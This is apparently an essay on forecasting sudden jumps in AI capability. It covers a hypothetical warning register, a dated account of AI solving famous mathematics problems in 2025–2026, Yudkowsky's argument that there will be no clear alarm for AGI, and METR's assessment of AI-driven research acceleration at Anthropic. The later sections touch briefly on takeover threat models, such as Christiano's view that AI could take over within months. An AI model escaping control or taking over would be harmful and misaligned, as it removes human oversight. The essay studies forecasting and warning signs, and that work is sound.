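| Jump | The best score rises from 34% to at least 59% by next 30 June |
| Scoring | An outside group runs all 400 tasks with the same tools and spending limit as before |
| Candidate precursors | January technique, March result on school-level problems, June result on extra compute |
| Proposed mechanism | Models that check their steps benefit more from extra compute |
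| Trend forecast | 40% |
| Chance of a jump from the base rate | 10% |
| Chance of a jump from the papers | 25% |
| Warning | Yes |

The forecaster gets 25% by treating the three papers as a single sign with a likelihood ratio of 3. The organisation issues a warning for any forecast of 20% or more. It used a trial year to choose this threshold, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of quiet periods, and can't change the threshold afterwards.

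Two reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts decide which papers meet a written definition of a candidate precursor. A third party then dates the entry and saves that day's version of the papers. Companies could also deposit a cryptographic hash of an unpublished result, as Anthropic did with software faults. When they later revealed the result, everyone could see how much warning outsiders had missed.

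Suppose the outside group reports a score of 61% on 10 February, so the warning was correct. The forecaster's squared error is (1 − 0.25)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.56, compared with 0.81 for someone who forecast the base rate. If no jump had come, her error would have been 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the base rate. Over many similar entries, a forecast of 25% has a lower average error than the base rate only if a jump follows more than 17.5% of the time.

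After two years the register has 80 entries, 8 for jumps and 72 for quiet periods. The organisation compares the paper-based forecasts with a simple rule that warns whenever a score has risen twice as fast as usual over the past three months.

| | Warnings based on papers | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps caught | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| False alarms in quiet periods | 3 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Median lead time | 7 months | 1 month |

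Both methods have a false-alarm rate of 4%, and four of the seven warnings from each were correct. But the simple rule mostly detects jumps that have already started, as the loss-based rule did in Howe's experiment. In this case, reading the papers gave people seven months of warning, six more than the simple rule did. If the simple rule had given as much warning, there would have been no reason to read the papers.

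Eight jumps are too few to say how good either method is. If a method catches four of the eight, the true share of jumps it would catch could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Estimating that share to within 15 percentage points would take about 43 jumps, or more than ten years at four a year. Adding benchmarks would help less than it seems, because AI scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

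## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026, read forward

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians, forecasters and AI researchers had been making dated predictions about this for two years, so we can go through the results in order and see what people expected at each point.

Before AI, mathematicians solved such problems slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that mathematicians settle about half of them every hundred years, or fewer than one in a hundred each year. AI Impacts warns that several biases could distort the figure. For example, people may remember some conjectures only because someone proved them.

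### Olympiad medals

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their score was one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

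That October, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* expected an open-source win in July 2026. In early July 2025, a related forecast shown on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) put the first gold for a publicly available language model in January 2026. About two weeks later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores, solving five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the time limit. Neither model was public yet, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but the ability had come months before the January date.

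According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good that quickly. But solving contest problems did not show that AI could do research. On 21 July, Willison (2025) quoted Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who follows AI closely, answering "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was now clearly on the horizon. Litt noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He added that developers might soon overcome some of the obstacles, such as long-term planning.

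Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), Metaculus users forecast when AI will solve another and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and August 2035 that August, after AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As a group, the forecasters did not treat those scores as a sign that AI would solve a problem sooner. However, only 14 people had answered by the first date and 18 by the second, so a few newcomers could have caused the change.

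Other forecasters were more open to the possibility. A week before the medals, the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* on Manifold stood at 31%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a looser question, also counting substantial help from AI, that the institute put to a panel. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less.

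### Open problems, October 2025 to April 2026

In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about a question in optimisation that had been open since 1983. It repeatedly gave him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He kept the correct parts, fed them back and asked again. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had proved a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. Quanta Magazine reports that Ryu thought the result good enough for a top optimisation journal, but he had checked every step himself.

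Other people were trying AI on problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website listing them in 2023, and by August 2025 it had nearly 1,000. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave batches of these problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

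On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to a different problem, about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had tried 700 of the problems marked as open. Its system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

The best forecast of the period came from Terence Tao, also at UCLA and a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' top award. In late 2025 he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would "very soon", in the next few years, be able to sweep through the literature and try thousands of conjectures, and that a great many would suddenly be solved, including a few high-profile ones. He gave no deadline or probability, but he was right about how it would happen.

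Litt was more cautious. In a podcast that Epoch AI released in January 2026, he said the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. When he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were "almost always nonsense". He predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize Problem by itself in the next ten years, and gave about a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time. His interviewers suggested that models might soon solve nearly all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems with known answers, but Litt didn't think that mattered much for research.

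Asked what would change his mind, Litt said he would look for an interesting new definition, a new technique, a theory, or a good conjecture.

In February a test called First Proof gave people a week to get AI models to answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen questions unlikely to be in the training data. With varying amounts of human help, the models answered more than half.

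In March 2025, Litt had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He had offered odds of 3 to 1, which implies a 25% chance of losing, and on the podcast he said that 25% felt only "a little bit low". Within weeks of the podcast, he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

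People betting on the same question had been more optimistic from the start. Besiroglu's (2025) market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, stood at 63% in October 2025. It fell to 56% in December and was back at 63% in April 2026, so First Proof had no lasting effect on it.

Ryu, who had by then joined OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that another year of progress would bring "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries". In April a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that mathematics was entering a golden age in which computers do the routine work and people supply the deeper ideas. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had predicted such an age in 2000 but had also written that it was unlikely to last long, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

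### From one conjecture to hundreds

In May a second Google DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 and most mathematicians had believed. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation, and that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to that.

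Alberto Romero writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that Litt's January assessment of AI's level was obsolete by this point. But one result could not show how much the models had improved. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* objects that OpenAI published no controls. An older model might have found the same counterexample if someone had run it on enough problems or prompted it better, and this problem might have been unusually easy for AI.

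Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems, a newer part of FrontierMath, still showed little change in the summer. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, and it rejected one solution because the people involved couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. It expanded the list to 50 problems on 31 July, and The Decoder reported the second accepted solution in August.

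On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, its next major model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public model's prices, or about $200 each. At that price, a company could afford to try thousands of problems.

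On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute to the mathematics. Litt's ten-year prediction had failed after eight months. Two weeks after the announcement, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even in three months.

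The largest release came two weeks later, on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from almost every area of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took three hours of ordinary computing on average. When the paper was written, OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal for difficult mathematics.

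One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled out only a sliver along each edge, which narrowed with height. OpenAI's model ruled out an eighth of the strip's width on each side, at every height. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

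Even people who followed AI were shocked. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had previously thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, found that AI had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), he had expected AI to solve a few eventually, but not all of them at once.

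On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

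### The size of the jump

In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked up when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four.

Fewer than 32 in those 34 years is an average of less than one a year, so by AI Impacts' formula, 32 in half a year is a jump of at least 34 years. At AI Impacts' own rate for notable conjectures, with half settled every hundred years, mathematicians would need about 56 years to settle 32 out of 100, which would make the jump about 55 years. Both figures are well above the ten-year threshold for a substantial jump but below the hundred-year threshold for a large one.

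The jump was also broader than the unit distance result might have suggested. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar share, 21%, for the October papers. One might have expected a higher share from AI, because a model can find a counterexample by searching.

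### Which results were precursors

Suppose the forecaster had been following these 100 problems and had defined a jump as more than eight resolved within twelve months, twice the previous record for a year. The total probably passed eight on 6 October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the papers released that day covered 90 of the top 500 problems on a separate list.

A system that can solve famous open problems can almost certainly solve Olympiad problems too, so a gold medal was close to a necessary step. But people already expected one soon. If the forecaster gave it a 50% chance by January 2026, then by the formula for necessary skills, seeing it should only double her estimated probability of a jump. The silver medal was weaker evidence, because it came from specialised systems that needed people to translate the problems.

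The Erdős solutions of January 2026 were leading results, although many of these problems were obscure and may have stayed open only because few people had tried them. First Proof showed that AI could also answer questions that working mathematicians cared about. The unit distance result was the closest match because it settled a prominent conjecture that experts had tried hard to prove.

None of these results obviously helped cause the October jump. The advances that most likely enabled it were the methods OpenAI used to train its model, which outsiders can't date because the company hasn't published them.

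The zeta result of 6 October may have been an enabling advance for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 45 days later. Port reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, so he must have started around the time OpenAI published its paper. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that his proof uses OpenAI's methods, since he might just have seen that the problem was within reach.

### When a warning was justified

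The forecaster's estimate has to start low, because in 34 years mathematicians had never resolved more than four of the problems in one year. A standard correction for events that have not yet happened puts the chance of exceeding four in the next year at about 3%. If she warns at 20%, the threshold used in the invented register, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about eight to raise her estimate that far.

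She might reasonably have judged the evidence as follows.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, given the earlier evidence | Chance of a jump within a year | Time before 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2 | 6% | 14 months |
| Erdős solutions and First Proof, January and February 2026 | 2 | 11% | Nearly 8 months |
| Unit distance, 20 May 2026 | 3 | 27% | 4½ months |

On these numbers, a warning was first justified on 20 May, with a lead time of four and a half months. The unit distance result gets the highest ratio because a new method that settles a prominent conjecture usually produces further results within a year. Waiting for the model to repeat its success would have delayed the warning until the ten results of 1 August and cut the lead time to two months.

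A warning in July 2025 would have been a false alarm, because the year it covered would have ended before the jump. First Proof is harder to judge. A forecaster with a threshold of 10% would have issued a warning after it, giving three months' notice. That threshold might have been sensible for a university deciding whether to rethink its doctoral projects, since the first steps take little effort. Litt's change of mind also shows that a careful sceptic could find the February evidence persuasive. But his bet concerned excellent papers in general and had a deadline of 2030, so an expert could expect to lose it without expecting dozens of famous problems to be solved by Christmas.

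Forecasters who waited for AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem would have had four weeks' warning. Those relying on the Metaculus question would still be waiting, because it requires a peer-reviewed publication. Its median dates of 2033 and 2035 therefore reflect expected publication delays as well as expected AI capability.

### Step, acceleration or threshold

The number of famous problems solved rose abruptly, but it is an all-or-nothing score, so it could have hidden steady progress.

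AI's success rate when developers tried many open problems shows some sign of such progress. In January, Google DeepMind's system solved four of 700, or 0.6%. In May, another DeepMind system solved nine of 353, or 2.5%. In October, OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9% (6% counting only full solutions). If the forecaster had extended the rise from January to May, she would have predicted about 15% for October, so the October release was below the trend by this measure.

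However, two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the three attempts involved different problems, systems and amounts of computing. OpenAI described its 4,000 problems as major, while many on Bloom's list were minor, so the success rates probably understate the improvement. The rates also give every problem equal weight. In January the best solutions were about as hard as a contest question. Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's opinion that one solution produced by October would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. That change is difficult to explain without some acceleration.

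The scale of the attempt made the jump sharper, because nobody had previously reported running a model this strong on thousands of open problems. OpenAI then published several weeks of work in a single night. If it had released each proof when the model found it, mathematicians would have seen a fast but visible rise through September.

The jump was probably fast progress crossing a threshold, along with an acceleration that nobody can yet measure. The control that The Intrinsic Perspective asked for in May would help to separate the two. It would give the October problems to the models of January and May, with the same prompt and the same three hours of computing, before those models can learn the answers. If the older models solved many of the problems, much of the jump came from people finally trying them. It would also help to know which problems the new model failed to solve, but OpenAI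 hadn't released that information when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) appeared.

### Where hindsight enters

Nobody was using this measure of the jump before the jump happened. djbinder counted the 100 problems in December 2026 because AI had just solved so many, and the threshold of eight in a year was also chosen afterwards. Forecasters in 2025 mostly asked about Olympiad medals, Millennium Prize Problems or excellent papers. A forecaster who had tracked Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems would have seen two accepted solutions by August and might have concluded that little was happening.

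The sequence of results is selective too. The table above omits two earlier results, mainly because the later ones look more like the jump. In October 2024, Meta announced an AI that could find Lyapunov functions, which show whether a changing system such as a swinging pendulum stays stable. Mathematicians had spent a century looking for a general way to find them. According to Live Science, the model found them for 10.1% of a set of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier methods. In 2025, Tao and three colleagues used a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and slightly improved on the best known solution to 23. At the time, either result could have looked like a better sign of research ability than an Olympiad medal. A forecaster who warned of a jump after the Lyapunov result would have raised a false alarm.

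As with AlphaGo, later accounts can exaggerate the surprise. In November 2026, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* said that AI had reached a level many mathematicians had not expected for years, if not decades. That fits Litt's January forecast. But a year earlier Tao had described almost exactly what OpenAI would do, and isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question showed a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem.

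The likelihood ratios are the weakest part of the judgement, because the person who chose them knew what followed. On 20 May the forecaster couldn't tell whether the unit distance result came from a much stronger model or through luck in a long search. If she had given the second explanation more weight and used a ratio of 1.5, her forecast would have been 16%, and she would not have warned until August.

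She could also have relied on Litt's signs, which were the most specific that any mathematician had offered in January. None had clearly appeared by May. The unit distance proof applied known tools in an unexpected place. Even the October papers often worked this way. The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The zeta paper includes a new sieve (a method for studying primes), but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Litt had said on the podcast that a new technique might just be a hundred old ones put together, but he did not include that in his list of signs.

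## Whether any published result would be accepted as an alarm

Daniel Litt had bet against AI, but a few weeks of new results in early 2026 led him to expect to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that there would be no such clear warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. He thought there would be signs, but that people would dispute every one of them until an AGI was running.

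His argument starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all appeared calm to one another.

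A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of evidence of coming advances, but no shared signal that would let people react without fear of looking foolish.

### Insiders who thought it was decades away

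Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If Wright and Fermi could not foresee their own breakthroughs, Yudkowsky argued, people further from the work have little hope of doing so. An invention arrives when the best-informed team is ready, but everyone else estimates how far away it is using what they know themselves.

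People remember both remarks because they turned out so wrong. A fair test would include every time a leading inventor said "fifty years", even the forgotten times when the inventor was right. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "decades" when an invention really was decades away. He claims that experts sound the same whether an invention is near or far off, a likelihood ratio of 1, but two examples can't establish that. AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Computers beat the best players at Go much sooner than Rémi Coulom expected, and at chess much later than Herbert Simon expected.

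Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Wright's could have been reasonable too. Before each roll, including the last, someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls. Likewise, if an invention has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year, a well-informed person will say "about fifty years" right up to the year it arrives. A long estimate shortly before the event doesn't prove that the expert overlooked anything, but it does mean that people who wait for estimates to shrink may get no warning.

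Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a word like "it" refers to. The best result was then between 50 and 60%, and a few months later somebody reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the panel had put little thought into its long forecasts. But GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, still scored only 71%, so the Winograd prediction seems to have held.

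Surveys give him better support. In one that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, 352 researchers estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing all human work. Those asked about "occupations" gave an aggregate estimate of 121 years, and those asked about "tasks" gave 44. The first group had already considered a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have led them to give a later date. A forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked contains very little information about AI.

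### How many breakthroughs are left

Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting no alarm is that we can't tell from a breakthrough how many more are needed. If we could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, he wrote, we might find that a computer winning at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. We can watch only one, so after each advance some people can say that AGI is near and others that the task was easier than it looked.

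This is the shortage of negative cases at its most extreme, because AGI will arrive at most once. For narrower jumps, people can collect cases, as in the invented register of forty benchmarks. A forecaster also doesn't have to know how many steps remain. The unit distance proof of May 2026 was a reason to expect models to solve more famous problems, although nobody knew what else they would need to do so. So Yudkowsky is right that no single result will make the arrival of AGI certain, but a result can still be strong enough evidence to act on. He would accept this, since he advised starting work at once rather than waiting for certainty.

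The people in the smoke experiment also had no plan. One reader of his essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could prepare in a similar way by choosing a sign in advance and agreeing on what to do when it appears.

### Four canaries from 2020

In 2020, Oren Etzioni tried to name such signs in an article that later inspired Cremer and Whittlestone's method. He wanted to replace speculation about superintelligence with something people could observe. He didn't count victories in games because he thought human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the same year, reprints his article with a reply to each part.

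| Canary | What Etzioni wanted to see | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing learning problems | AI that decides what to learn, gathers the data and sets its own targets | Partly: AI carries out much of the research, but people mostly direct it |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations | Disputed |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications, consulting colleagues | Partly: AI can discuss symptoms and read scans, but doesn't do the whole job |
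| Conversation | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Yes, since about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 |

The entry for cars shows how people can dispute even a concrete sign. By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation Etzioni had in mind.

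Etzioni thought that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The reply agrees that his canaries are real signs but objects that they would come too late. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level, while learning to make such systems safe might take many years. The reply compares Etzioni's plan to cutting the pandemic budget until a local epidemic has begun.

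They disagree about whether a canary would be useful, which requires its lead time to be longer than the preparation it is supposed to trigger, but neither side gave a figure for either length of time. The conversation canary has given at least four years of warning so far, which favours Etzioni, although few people treated ChatGPT as the signal to start designing off-switches. The first canary could give almost no warning, because an AI that frames its own research problems is nearly an automated AI researcher. In 2020 even the reply's author thought such an AI probably wouldn't appear within ten years.

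### Milestones that researchers named

Forecasters now argue about automated AI research more than any other jump, because a system that could do it might cause many others. In 2025, Field and colleagues asked the 25 researchers they interviewed what milestones they expected or what would change their minds, and 22 of the interviews include an answer.

Much of the evidence on whether AI has reached those milestones comes from one company, Anthropic. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for eleven weeks, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

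| Milestone named in 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Met by the time of the interviews |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Met for mathematical proofs |
| Software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Perhaps |
| Researchers ten times as productive with AI | Only by Anthropic employees' own estimates |
| The most advanced models kept for internal use | Partly |
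| Better judgement of research ideas, even in unfamiliar fields | Partly |
| AI trains a model with seven billion weights almost unaided | No clear case |
| AI invents a new post-training method and proves it on a large model | Outsiders can't tell |

The professor who asked for 10,000 correct lines of code wanted to know whether AI could rewrite most of PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than 10,000 lines, but thousands of people don't have to use and maintain it, as they do with PyTorch.

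The researcher who named 40-hour tasks assumed that the length doubles every four months and that about five more doublings were needed, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of that schedule. At his rate, the figure would have reached 40 hours by about September, after less than two more doublings. However, the measurement is weak at this length because the test suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, even after METR more than doubled the number in January, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

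Productivity is even harder to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size, coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

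The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when METR reported. A delay of a few months may just be normal testing. Wen and colleagues' system for judging ideas did better than specialists at predicting which of two methods would win, but it had been trained on thousands of similar comparisons.

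So Anthropic and others have met several of these milestones as worded, but a sceptic could reject nearly all of them. One of the researchers, a forecaster, had told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. A vaguer milestone, such as "researchers are not needed anymore", is closer to the danger but may not be visible until it is too late to prepare.

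### A threshold written in advance

Anthropic has tried choosing a sign beforehand. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in computing power.

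METR's results fall almost exactly on this line. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

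Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a separate report on where the company stood. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

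The written threshold narrowed the argument to whether AI had sped up research by a factor of two, since nobody in this exchange disputed that it was speeding research up. But a threshold of two can't settle the question when the estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the answer also depends on which earlier period counts as normal. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is.

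Outsiders can't check the estimate either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the acceleration could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. If he is right, a responsible company has the most reason to hide the most useful precursors.

Meanwhile, concern about AI had become respectable even though people had not agreed on what would count as an alarm. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disagreeing, but the fear of looking foolish kept experts quiet for less time than he expected.

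### How forecasts changed in November

The METR report changed more minds than any published benchmark result had. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

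They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had earlier given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median estimate had been about 2030. In this forecast, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

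Their earlier model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. So they ran the model again and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Half of those had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May, and simpler methods gave later dates too. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gave the middle of 2028.

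The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, and an error in either source would move several dates at once. Keeping only the simulations that match a measurement also treats that measurement as exact. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3 times with 80% of it due to AI, then AI is speeding up progress by only about 1.24 times. That would not be surprising, because Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

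Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had argued that advanced AI would arrive gradually, gave three days of talks after the report. Mowshowitz writes that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only a little and asked why others had needed to hear it from METR. The public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released six weeks earlier, already included Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Perhaps forecasters had discounted the figure because it came from a company with products to sell. People acted when METR, an outside group, reached a similar conclusion, although they could see little of its evidence, so the source seems to have mattered as much as the finding.

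### Reasons to expect bottlenecks

METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as it advances and depends on a growing supply of compute. It found no significant obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

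A huge gain in individual productivity may do little for overall progress. Suppose AI makes 45% of the work on a new model 12 times faster and leaves the rest at its old pace. The whole job then takes 55% + 45% ÷ 12, or about 59%, of the old time, so progress is 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. The employees' figure of 12 and the group's figure of 1.7 could therefore both be correct, and the acceleration could be close to its limit. Progress would get much faster only if AI took over more of the remaining work. If AI made 90% of the work 12 times faster, progress would be 5.7 times as fast.

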